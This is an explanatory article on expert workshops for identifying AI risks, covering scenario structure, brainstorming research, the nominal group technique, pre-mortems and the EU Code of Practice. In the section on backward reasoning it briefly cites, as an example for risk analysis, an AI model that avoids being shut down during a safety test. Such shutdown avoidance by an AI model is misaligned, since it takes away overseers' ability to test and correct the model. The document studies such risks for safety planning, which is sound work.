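# Expert workshops for generating AI risk scenarios, and how their results compare with other ways of asking experts

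## What a scenario workshop is for and how one runs

A scenario workshop is a timed meeting in which a small group works out how a technology could cause harm. The group starts from a description of a system and ends with a written list of possible harms, often with ideas for preventing them. Safety engineers and government planners ran such exercises long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. The workshops are one kind of expert elicitation, which is any formal procedure for getting judgments from experts, whether ideas or numbers.

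Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, describe fifteen workshops they ran in the summer of 2025. In a typical workshop, four to seven people who had been recruited separately used a shared digital board of sticky notes. They worked through a short tutorial and picked one member to take notes. The researchers then gave them a description of Salieri, a voice chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support, and told them to think like developers at the company behind it. Each risk had to be concrete enough for another developer to understand and act on. "Mental health" was too vague, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was acceptable because a developer can design against a chatbot that flatters its user. The session took an hour and three-quarters, and each participant received £20.

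The 82 participants were "experts" only in a loose sense. Of them, 43% were researchers, 37% worked in the private sector and 20% were students. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and every group included at least two people with a computer science background, but nobody had to be a specialist in risk. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) departs further from the usual meaning of "expert", though people who talk to a chatbot every day may well know things about it that its engineers do not. Its eleven teams also brainstormed the risks of a chatbot companion, and the study focused on young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from outside the United States and Europe, because the literature on AI risk under-represents them.

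A scenario workshop is a way to explore possible futures, not to predict which will happen. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveyed ways of looking ahead at AI, from novels to expert studies, and concluded that none predicts reliably. They can still widen the range of futures people have considered, so that fewer come as a surprise, and give people a common language for discussing them. Groups have an advantage over questionnaires, which record what experts think but not why. However, if the topic or guest list is too narrow, the group sees only part of the problem, and if either is too broad, the exercise becomes unmanageable.

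### The parts of a risk scenario

A risk scenario describes a chain of events that leads from a cause, through conditions and failed safeguards, to a harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) list what a well-formed scenario should contain: the initiating hazard or threat, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order (human actions as well as technical states), the points where safeguards may hold or fail, and the final harm. Beginners tend to confuse hazards with harms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a hazard as a source of risk, which for AI is often a capability, property or tendency of the model. A harm is the bad outcome that people suffer.

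In an invented scenario for a companion like Salieri, the hazard is the language model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. The preconditions are that one user has epilepsy and habitually talks his decisions over with the companion. One evening he tells it that his tablets make him foggy and that he would rather stop taking them. It replies that he knows his own body best, and he stops. The company's filter against medical advice fails because it reacts to questions and he never asked one. The pharmacy's text message about his uncollected prescription also fails, because he deletes it. Three weeks later he has a seizure while driving. The car's automatic braking works and takes off most of the speed before the car hits a wall, and he breaks a collarbone.

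Without the preconditions, the story would seem to apply to every user of the product, and readers would overrate the danger. A developer who read it without the safeguards would learn only that flattery is bad, and not that a filter misses statements. The braking is included because the same chain of events could end in a death without it.

By this standard, most sticky notes are not scenarios. "Sycophantic relationships with the companion", for example, is only a hazard. Workshops mostly produce fragments like this, which somebody has to assemble into scenarios afterwards.

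### Generation before estimation

Experts can generate scenarios, or they can estimate how likely or severe existing ones are. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as a triplet of what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Generating scenarios supplies the first part, which experts need before they can estimate the other two.

The arithmetic shows why. Let A be the event that the companion endorses stopping the medicine, B that the user stops, and C that he then crashes. The probability of a crash by this route is

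P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Every factor refers to an event that someone had to think of first, and the conditions after the bar come from the causal order of the story. Touzet and colleagues make the same point in general terms: analysts need a coherent scenario before they can define how events relate and calculate conditional probabilities.

A missing scenario does more damage to a risk estimate than a badly estimated one. If analysts add up the risk from every scenario on their list, any scenario nobody listed contributes zero, and the total doesn't show that it is missing. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central limitation of current risk analysis for the most advanced AI is that analysts cannot complete the list of large-scale harms to which they might assign probabilities.

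Surveys ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction, and respondents answer without describing how it would happen. An analyst can also set aside some probability for events nobody has thought of. But these estimates aren't broken down into steps, so they can't be used to decide which safeguard to strengthen, and two experts who both answer 5% may have entirely different events in mind.

Unlike in the Salieri session, experts in an estimation workshop are given a scenario and don't have to invent one. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts met online for two hours to consider a malicious actor trying to develop malware with help from a language model. They received a baseline of 25% for the actor's chance of success without that help, then worked through five hacking tasks as evidence. For each task, they spent seven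 and a half minutes on a private estimate with a short rationale, five minutes on a moderated discussion, and two and a half minutes on a final estimate.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how closely to link scenario writing and estimation. Touzet and colleagues want the two closely integrated, with scenarios designed from the start for analysts to quantify. Carpenter and colleagues, who model the process mathematically, find value in keeping the people who speculate independent of those who estimate. These positions may be compatible, since a team can write scenarios in a form that suits estimators and still have other people do the estimating. Writers who know they must supply a number next may avoid events that are hard to quantify. But if they never meet an estimator, they may produce stories that nobody can break into steps.

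### Ideate, converge, decide

A generation workshop usually has three stages, which Govers and colleagues call ideate, converge and decide. They credit the stages to Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming.

The group starts the ideate stage with the description of the system and a prompt. The prompt can range from a blank board to a detailed template for describing what a particular user sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. The group then produces an unsorted list of possible effects, good and bad.

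In the converging stage, participants turn the notes on the board into a list, adding new ones as they go. In the Salieri sessions, they colour-coded each note as a benefit, a risk or neutral, wrote further notes where an existing one suggested a related risk, and grouped similar notes. In the sessions that began with a blank board, participants spent the whole second half grouping earlier ideas and adding more specific ones to the groups.

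In the decide stage, participants attach mitigations to the risks. In the Futures Wheel sessions, where participants repeatedly ask what would happen next, a mitigation had to be something that a company, public officials or users themselves could do. Despite the stage's name, participants don't decide whether Salieri should go on sale, and they don't estimate how likely a risk is. In this study, separate raters scored the items afterwards.

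Three teams that worked on the companion without AI assistance produced 80 risks, 29 benefits and 54 mitigations in total, or about 27 risks per team. The teams would be expected to list fewer mitigations than risks if they ran short of time at the end, but the difference does not prove that they left risks unaddressed, because one mitigation can address several risks.

### Reasoning forward and backward

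A group can build a scenario by reasoning forward from a system or an event to the harm that could follow, or backward from a harm to the ways it could have come about.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could borrow from other industries. Koessler and Schuett started with an international standard on risk assessment and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which gave them more than a hundred. They then dropped those that suit only business risks, neglect rare disasters, or exist to check hardware or routine human tasks. Of the ten that remained, three are for identifying risks, five for analysing them and two for judging whether they are acceptable. The analysis group includes the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over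 several anonymous rounds.

Their forward technique is scenario analysis. A company picks a few driving forces, such as the number of rival developers or the direction of regulation, and combines them into possible futures. Two forces with two settings each give four futures. The group then asks what risks each one would create or worsen. "Scenario" here means a state of the world, which is broader than a risk scenario. The group works out the chain from cause to harm only when it starts asking about risks.

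Their backward technique is the fishbone method, named for a diagram that looks like a fish's skeleton. The harm goes at the head, and categories of cause, such as equipment, people and management, branch off the spine. The group keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, the head is a failed tyre, and one cause under equipment is mismatched tyres, which resulted from replacing an old tyre with a newer version. For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggest putting a model that avoids being shut down during a safety test at the head. Working backward from there raises practical questions, such as whether anyone is watching the model when researchers change shifts.

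Each direction has weaknesses when used alone. Scenario analysis offers no guidance on choosing the driving forces, and Koessler and Schuett report little evidence that the futures it yields occur. The fishbone method is less likely than plain brainstorming to miss causes, but a group that forgets a category misses every cause in it, and asking "why?" may add little on questions participants have already thought about for years. Koessler and Schuett recommend using several techniques together.

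Engineers have more formal versions of both. An event tree runs forward from one event through a series of yes-or-no questions. Touzet and colleagues start theirs with the release of a model that can write convincing phishing messages. It branches on whether attackers adapt the model and whether existing defences detect the attacks, and ends in outcomes from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. A fault tree runs backward from a disaster, linking its causes with AND and OR. The bow-tie diagram combines the two, with the risk in the middle, causes on the left and consequences on the right. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) used one with developers of AI agents. Each developer placed a risk from their own product at the centre, filled in both sides, and named the controls that could prevent it or limit the damage.

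Koessler and Schuett doubt that event trees and fault trees can do much on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, because these methods reduce everything to binary events in straight causal lines. The same doubt applies to the five-part scenario. The epilepsy story fits a line well, but a race between companies is a loop in which each cuts safety work because the others do. A group that writes the race as a line leaves out the feedback that drives it.

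### Who uses the scenarios

Governments have long used foresight exercises for other purposes and have recently begun applying them to AI. The UK Government Office for Science publishes a toolkit of such methods, the United Nations runs a Futures Lab, and the UK's National Risk Register plots threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on a single matrix of likelihood and impact. Companies can buy software with these exercises built in, and Microsoft publishes its own template for assessing the impact of AI systems. Practice is less consistent among AI developers. Touzet and colleagues find that publicly available scenarios mostly cover a single field, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, and do not usually trace the whole chain from hazard to harm.

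Scenarios have also become a matter of compliance for companies that sell the most advanced models in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread across society or markets. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice that providers can follow to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Providers may show compliance by other means, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

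Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a provider first identifies its systemic risks, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It then develops scenarios for each risk that are "appropriate" in number and level of detail. The glossary defines a scenario only as one in which the risk might materialise, so the provider decides whether to include preconditions or failed safeguards. The provider must base its risk modelling on these scenarios, and then separately estimate probability and severity, which it can do in terms as rough as "moderate".

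Expert input, including a workshop, is optional under the Code. "Expert interviews and/or panels" is one of its eight example ways to gather background information, alongside web searches, literature reviews and consultations with lay people. Providers use this information to draw up their first list of risks, the step where a workshop would fit most naturally.

The Code also calls for "at least state-of-the-art" modelling methods. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that the Code never defines these methods and that the field has no consensus on them. The Code's glossary does define the phrase, as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, but it names no risk-modelling method, so the objection still holds for anyone who has to choose one.

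The scenarios a provider chooses affect its later obligations under the Code. When it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it must match the skill and effort of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. It can avoid some outside evaluation by treating a new model as similarly safe to an older one, but only if it foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. That condition is easier to meet for a provider that has listed few scenarios.

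## Why groups that talk produce fewer ideas, and how structure helps

A provider that wants a long list of scenarios will probably start by having its experts talk round a table, but a 1958 experiment found that talking groups produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Three psychologists, Taylor, Berry and Block, were testing Osborn's 1957 claim that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Osborn recommended that groups follow four rules: aim for quantity, welcome wild ideas, criticise nothing, and build on what others say. The psychologists compared talking teams of four with nominal groups, in which people brainstorm alone and the researchers pool their lists, counting each idea once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas.

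*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with pairs, showed no difference.

### What goes wrong when people talk

The simplest explanation is production blocking, which means that only one person can speak at a time and everyone else has to wait. Evaluation apprehension, the fear of other people's judgment, makes people hold back ideas that might sound ignorant or awkward. Free riding, or leaving the work to others, is tempting when nobody will know who contributed what. A group can also suffer from fixation, where it keeps to the first speakers' line of thought.

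Diehl and Stroebe, at the University of Tübingen, ran four experiments to separate the effects of blocking, fear and free riding. To test free riding, they asked 48 schoolboys how to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. They told some boys that they would assess each person's output, and others that only the pooled total counted. Groups that talked produced about 24 ideas when only the total counted and 32 when each person was assessed. Nominal groups, whose members worked alone, produced 65 and 84. Whether the boys talked or worked alone explained 83% of the variation in output, and the assessment rule explained 8%.

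Fear of being judged reduces the number of ideas people produce, but it explains only part of the gap between groups that talk and people working alone. Students brainstorming alone produced over a third fewer ideas on every topic when they believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or that fellow students would watch a recording. When Diehl and Stroebe added the same threat to both talking and solitary sessions, the gap stayed large.

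The last experiment isolated the effect of blocking. Sixty students, in teams of four, had fifteen minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when a teammate was speaking, and had to wait until every light was off before they spoke. Some of those who had to wait could also hear their teammates through earphones. Other students saw the same lights but were allowed to ignore them.

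| How the four people worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Talking face to face | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | 106 |

The students who heard nothing could not be heard by their teammates or distracted by their teammates' ideas, and they knew that the researchers would assess them individually. Waiting by itself cut their output by more than half. With only three teams in each condition, the exact averages are unreliable, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is too wide to attribute to the small sample.

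A shortage of airtime doesn't explain it either, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the face-to-face groups. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait to speak, and so stop thinking of new ones. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later tested whether waiting disrupts thinking itself by imposing such delays on individuals at computer terminals. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, concludes that waiting does disrupt thinking.

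In 1991 Mullen, Johnson and Salas pooled the existing experiments in a meta-analysis and confirmed that talking groups do worse than nominal groups in both the quantity and quality of ideas. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was in the room, and when members spoke their ideas into a recorder instead of writing them down. They thought this pattern fitted social explanations such as fear of judgment much better than blocking, and fitted free riding worst. Diehl and Stroebe disputed that conclusion the same year, and they seem to have had the stronger argument about causes. A larger group means both a longer wait and a bigger audience, so comparing group sizes can't separate the two effects, as the experiment with lights did.

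Fear may still matter more among experts than among students. In a 1969 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe describe, Collaros and Anderson told members of some groups that everyone else in the group had done this kind of task before. Those groups produced the fewest ideas and reported the most reluctance to speak. Diehl and Stroebe suspected free riding instead, since people may have left the job to those who seemed better qualified. Under either explanation, a workshop may produce fewer ideas if each participant believes the others are the real specialists.

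Hiding names may not lead people to produce more ideas. *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance* (Wöllner, Schweisfurth and Brem, 2026) describes an experiment in which 216 students wrote product ideas alone. The researchers promised to keep all names secret, to name the students behind the top three ideas after an anonymous evaluation, or to attribute every idea openly. Students who reported more fear of judgment wrote fewer ideas, but the number of ideas did not differ significantly between the three rules, either in this experiment or in a second one with 192 students. Fear was fairly low, at 2.8 on a seven-point scale, and people writing alone have less to fear than people speaking up in front of a senior colleague.

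### Five experts and one list

Suppose that five experts spend twenty minutes alone listing the risks of an AI companion, and write 14, 11, 9, 16 and 10 items. That makes 60 entries, but many overlap. One risk, say emotional dependence, appears on all five lists, two appear on four lists, four on three lists and seven on two. The remaining 21 entries appear on one list each. Counting each risk once gives

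1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 21 = 35 different risks.

Four people talking produce about half as many ideas as four people working alone, according to *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* (Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy, 2018). If the same ratio holds for five, the talking group would list 17 or 18. The fair comparison is with the 35, not the 60, because people in a conversation rarely repeat an idea they have just heard.

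In a conversation, the 21 risks that only one expert wrote down are probably the most likely to go unmentioned, because nobody else will raise a risk if the one expert who thought of it doesn't get a turn. Somebody will still raise emotional dependence, because more than one expert thought of it.

Somebody also has to decide which entries are duplicates, such as whether "users stop seeing friends" is the same risk as "users become dependent". In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, two assistants agreed on 99.64% of all possible pairs of ideas. But 60 entries make 1,770 pairs, nearly all of them obviously different. At that rate the assistants would still disagree on about six pairs, enough to change the total of 35 by several risks.

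Pooling experts' separate lists helps only to the extent that the lists differ, and lists can overlap even when people never meet. In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, participants listed uses for everyday objects, with or without Google, and their answers were combined into thousands of simulated nominal groups of up to twenty people. For an umbrella, small groups that had used Google produced more distinct uses, but from nine members upwards the groups without Google produced more. For a shield, the groups without Google produced more at every size. Experts who prepare by reading the same well-known list of AI risks could lose variety in the same way.

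### Writing before talking

The nominal group technique, despite its name, is a real meeting. *Ideometrics* traces it to the management scholars Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson, who introduced it around 1970, partly to stop outspoken people from dominating. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* describes the steps. Participants receive the question in advance, then spend up to twenty minutes of the meeting silently writing answers. The facilitator goes round the table, taking one idea from each person per round and copying it word for word onto a flipchart. Nobody discusses anything until the ideas run out. The group then clarifies what the items mean and votes.

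Participants still wait for a turn, but their ideas are already on paper, so the wait does little harm. Diehl and Stroebe recommended nearly the same order: generate alone, then meet to discuss and evaluate. The usual advice is at most seven people, since the group has to go through everyone's list. *MycoKey Round Table Discussions of Future Directions in Research*, which describes scientists using the technique to plan work on fungal toxins, allows 40 to 70 minutes per question and gives 15 to 25 answers as a common target. A group with fewer than 15 usually goes back to writing. Treating 25 as a ceiling would be a mistake in a risk workshop, because people tend to produce obvious ideas first and rare ones later.

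In brainwriting, people write silently in rounds, so they can read one another's ideas without waiting to speak. In one version, each person writes an idea on a slip of paper and passes it to a neighbour, who either adds to it or passes it on and starts a new slip. Paulus and colleagues report that in one of their own workshops, writing produced twice as many ideas as talking. They also cite experiments in which writing groups beat nominal groups. That would be notable because an earlier review by Stroebe and Diehl found that even the best remedies only brought people up to the level they would have reached alone. But much of the favourable evidence comes from Paulus's own research group and from short sessions. Nobody has compared different ways of passing slips or tested how large a writing group should be. The most useful finding may be that when people work alone again after the exchange,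 they produce ideas prompted by the slips they read.

Typing into a shared system also removes the wait. *An experimental investigation of the effects of group size* reports that groups of eighteen typing together produced more and better ideas than groups of three or nine. But eighteen people should outproduce three under almost any arrangement, so a harder test is to compare a typing group with the same number of people working alone (a nominal group). Dennis and Valacich, in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming* (1999), conceded that small typing groups gain nothing over nominal groups and might do worse. They claimed a clear advantage for groups of nine or more, citing experiments with groups of up to twelve by Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues in *Electronic Brainstorming and Group-Size* (1992). A reply, *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, argued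 that the evidence did not establish this. The dispute hardly matters for a workshop of four to seven people, since neither side gives a reason to expect typing together to beat working alone.

Set categories help with fixation more than with blocking. When a question is broad, people consider the parts that come to mind first and ignore the others. Paulus and colleagues recommend dividing the question so that each part gets some attention and people get past the obvious answers. For an AI companion, the parts might be harms to the user, to the user's family, and to people who never use the product.

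A facilitator can also give each expert a different part of the problem. In an experiment by Harkins and Petty (1982), people wrote ideas on cards and dropped them into a shared box, so nobody could tell who had written what. Those who believed that each member had a different object to think about wrote more than those who believed that everyone had the same one. However, when the work is divided this way, only one person looks at each part, and the group may miss a harm that falls outside every category. Researchers have directly tested whether set categories work better than a blank board for AI harms in particular.

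Some talking groups do about as well as the same number of people working alone. Pairs come closest, and they produce the most ideas per person of any talking group. Larger groups do much better if the facilitator asks people to keep each idea short and leave out stories.

### What discussion is good for

Defenders of group discussion reply that a long list of ideas is not a goal in itself. Discussion could help people combine ideas, understand one another and choose well, and a count of ideas would not measure those benefits.

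In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, ideas from talking groups and nominal groups were about equally original and feasible on average, which suggests that combining ideas did not improve them. Nominal groups also had several times as many good ideas. But a suggestion about guest workers fits in one sentence, while a risk scenario is a chain of events. In the epilepsy story, a neurologist would know that patients give up tablets that make them foggy, and an engineer would know that the filter reacts only to questions. Each could list one fragment alone, but they would have to talk to join them. The classic experiments didn't measure whether discussion helps people join fragments in this way, and this is the best reason to keep a discussion in a scenario workshop. A meeting can also be held to reach agreement. *Effectiveness of Nominal and Interacting Group Decision Processes* starts from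 the case of research and marketing departments, which depend on each other for new products but see things differently.

*From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) directly tested the claim about choosing well. In groups of three, 138 Amsterdam students suggested ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then chose their best ideas. Talking groups did both tasks together, while members of nominal groups did both alone. The nominal groups averaged 57 ideas, compared with 27 for the talking groups. They also averaged 13 good ideas, meaning ideas that scored above average on both originality and feasibility, compared with 4 for the talking groups.

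The advantage disappeared when the groups chose among their ideas. Both kinds of group selected equally good ideas, but these were no better than the average idea each had produced. Choosing at random would have worked about as well, and groups with more good ideas to choose from did not choose better ones. The talking groups were still happier with their choices, rating them 7.4 out of 9, compared with 6.6 for the other groups.

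Rietzschel also reviews two experiments in which people brainstormed alone and then met to choose ideas, much as in the nominal group technique. Putman and Paulus (2003) found that these participants picked more original ideas than groups that had talked throughout, but Faure (2004) found no difference. Working alone first therefore led to choices at least as good, though this is weaker support for it than the raw idea counts would suggest. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, found that even slight negativity could significantly sway the technique's closing vote.

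Paulus and colleagues describe a consistent bias towards feasible ideas over novel ones. In a risk workshop, the closest equivalent to feasibility is plausibility, so a group that shortens its list during the session will tend to keep the harms everyone already expects and drop the unusual one that a single expert thought of. A product team has to choose because it can build only a few things, but a risk workshop can keep its full list for separate raters to score later, as in the Salieri study.

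## Pre-mortems: starting from a failure that has already happened

Silent writing helps people who can't get a turn to speak. It does less for an engineer who stays quiet about doubts because the boss is proud of the project. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem for people in that position. The leader tells the group that the failure has already happened, and the group explains why. As in the fishbone method, participants reason backward from a harm, but in a pre-mortem they treat the harm as a fact.

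### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set out the steps for a team that is about to start a project:

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, people work alone and write down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
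4. The leader asks each person in turn, beginning with the project manager, to read out one reason that nobody has read yet. The turns continue until the group has recorded every reason.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Steps 3 and 4 are nearly the same as the nominal group technique, so Klein's main addition is the announcement that the project has failed. He doesn't explain why the project manager reads first, but a manager who names a flaw in their own plan probably makes it easier for junior people to point out flaws too.

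In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. During the pre-mortem, a member who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting said that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another example, an executive explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project by saying that interest had waned when the chief executive retired. Klein invented the method and chose these examples, so they don't show how often a pre-mortem turns up something this useful.

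Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, took up the method soon after Klein published it. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, describes their version. The facilitator presents a vivid failure in which the project ran far over budget, lawsuits followed, and former teammates avoid eye contact in the street. Everyone then writes in silence for up to twenty minutes, until fewer than a fifth are writing at any one time. The team also invites a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. The whole group, rather than the manager alone, then works out what to do about each risk. EFCOG advises holding the session early in a project, while people can still list a risk without seeming to accuse a colleague.

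### The same exercise for an AI system

In Klein's version, a team asks why its own project failed. An AI product can succeed for its maker and still injure people outside the company, so the exercise needs some changes. A template from MITRE (2019), a non-profit that does research for the US government, helps adapt it. The team first describes the outcomes of the failure, but not the causes, in extreme language and asks who is sad about it. It then lists the causes and discusses whether meeting all of its current goals would have prevented the failure.

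For an example, take ArcLight, a medical AI that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. Govers and colleagues used it as the system under discussion in three of their workshops, though not for a pre-mortem. The facilitator might read out:

> It is March 2030. For two years ArcLight chose who got a kidney in forty hospitals, and last week the health ministry switched it off. Patients who should have had transplants died on the waiting list. Their families are suing. Take ten minutes to write down, without talking, every reason this happened. At least one must be something we did or failed to do.

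A dialysis nurse might write that cleaners and kitchen staff took off their wrist sensors at work, and that ArcLight treated missing readings as normal, so these patients looked healthier than they were. A surgeon writes that overruling the ranking meant typing a justification at three in the morning, and that she stopped doing it after the first year. An engineer remembers that the team retrained the model only on patients who had received kidneys, so it learned nothing about the people it passed over. The product manager admits testing in only one teaching hospital because no other was ready before launch. The wild card, a retired accident investigator, suspects a private clinic noticed that dehydrated patients scored as sicker and told its own patients to drink nothing before their blood tests.

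These are all causes, and none is yet a risk scenario. The nurse's note gives a hazard (the model treats missing data as a sign of good health) and a precondition (jobs in which people can't wear the sensor). The surgeon's note gives the safeguard that failed. In the discussion after the reading round, participants can then join the two into a chain that ends with a particular cleaner dying on the waiting list. Because people in a pre-mortem are explaining why something happened, they tend to list what went wrong and forget what should have stopped it. The facilitator can ask of each note, "What should have caught this?"

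MITRE's last question is hard to apply to the ArcLight case. If the team's goals were forty hospitals and faster allocation, it met them and the patients still died, so a project manager who looked only for ways to strengthen the plan would miss the problem.

The prompt also determines which failure the group explains. People who hear that patients died on the waiting list will not suggest that ArcLight leaked medical records. With a looser prompt, such as "It is 2030 and this system has caused a disaster", one person explains a data leak while another explains a death, and their reasons don't fit together. The facilitator can run several short rounds with a different failure in each, or let the group describe the failure, as MITRE does. The prompt can also specify only the size of the disaster. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors did this for terrorism, according to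 Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). They counted an incident as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, thresholds similar to those in some laws on advanced AI.

### Where the 30% comes from

Advocates of the pre-mortem often say that it improves foresight by 30%. The figure goes back to a 1989 study in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, varying when the events took place and whether they were certain. Imagining that a future event has already happened, and then explaining it, is called prospective hindsight.

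*The premortem*, a short review of the evidence by Collins, reports that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. At that rate, someone who could think of ten reasons why a project might fail would think of thirteen if told that it had failed. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra three could be good, vague or wrong.

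Klein's article described this count of explanations as a 30% improvement in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Collins points out the difference. To justify the word "correctly", the researchers would have needed events with known causes and would have had to count how many of the reasons matched them. Ten years after Klein's article, EFCOG cited it for the claim that studies had shown an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

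Pre-mortems seem to help because participants treat the failure as certain. Collins attributes the 1989 gain to this certainty, and reports that later researchers also credited what they called the certainty frame. If that is right, the date in "It is 2030 and this system has caused a disaster" matters little, and a facilitator who softens "has caused" to "may have caused" removes the part that helps.

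### Confidence in the plan

Later experiments mostly measured how sure people were that a plan would work. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students judge a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown under five conditions. By Collins's account, students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence as students who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group, perhaps because that group had lost the most.

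Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident before, and confidence ratings don't show whether they were. The later recovery in confidence may not be an improvement either, because a team that has just written a fix beside every risk may feel reassured before anyone has built any of the fixes.

Because of this effect, experts who estimate the chance of a disaster straight after a pre-mortem will probably give a higher figure than they would have given after listing pros and cons, even though they have learned nothing new about the system. This is another reason to have other people make the estimates, or at least to make them on another day.

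In the 2020 poster *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested a less dramatic plan. Students read an email from their university saying that, after a possible security breach, they had five days to change their passwords or lose network access. Some of the 53 students then imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did a filler task. The pre-mortem lowered confidence more than either alternative, by about four-fifths of a standard deviation (d = 0.81).

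A second experiment in the poster compared 43 students who did the pre-mortem alone or in groups. Keysor and colleagues had predicted that groups would lose more confidence, but they found no significant difference in confidence or understanding of the plan. They took this as a sign that working in groups did no harm, but with about twenty people on each side, only a large difference would have shown up. Earlier brainstorming research found that working in groups reduced the number of ideas. Keysor and colleagues didn't compare ideas, and they left reasons, solutions and forecasts to future studies, so the poster doesn't show whether a group pre-mortem finds fewer causes than the same people would find separately.

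*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all, who worked alone on basketball and fantasy football predictions, health goals and anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise. The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people explaining an imagined failure blamed more of it on things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck, and were no more likely than the others to take steps such as doing further research.

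Blaming the weather is harmless in fantasy football, but the equivalent in a company that makes a chatbot would be a list full of malicious users, careless regulators and reckless competitors, with little on it that the company could fix. Klein's reading round may reduce the problem, because colleagues can object, but Gandhi and colleagues tested individuals, so their study doesn't show whether it does. Because of this problem, the ArcLight prompt asks for at least one reason that lies with the team.

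### How many risks, and how good

A 2016 experiment with professionals bore more directly on Klein's claim about correctness. Gallop's doctoral dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), reports the experiment, and Collins describes the method. The researchers put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project, which involved taking a torpedo that exploded on contact and fitting it with a fuse that would set it off near the target. The researchers had based the project on a real case, so they knew of serious risks that the original planners had missed.

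Senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks, suggested better changes to the plan, and were more successful at naming the risks the real planners had overlooked. Gallop found the pre-mortem better on three of the study's hypothesis tests.

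This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem helps people find better risks and doesn't just make them gloomier. But teams that follow Klein's steps write in silence and then read in turn, while brainstorming teams usually talk, and silent writing works better than talking even when nobody mentions failure. The pre-mortem teams may therefore have done better because they wrote first, because they imagined a disaster, or both. A cleaner test would have all teams write alone and then read in turn, but tell only some of them that the project had failed. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because the 101 people made up only about twenty teams.

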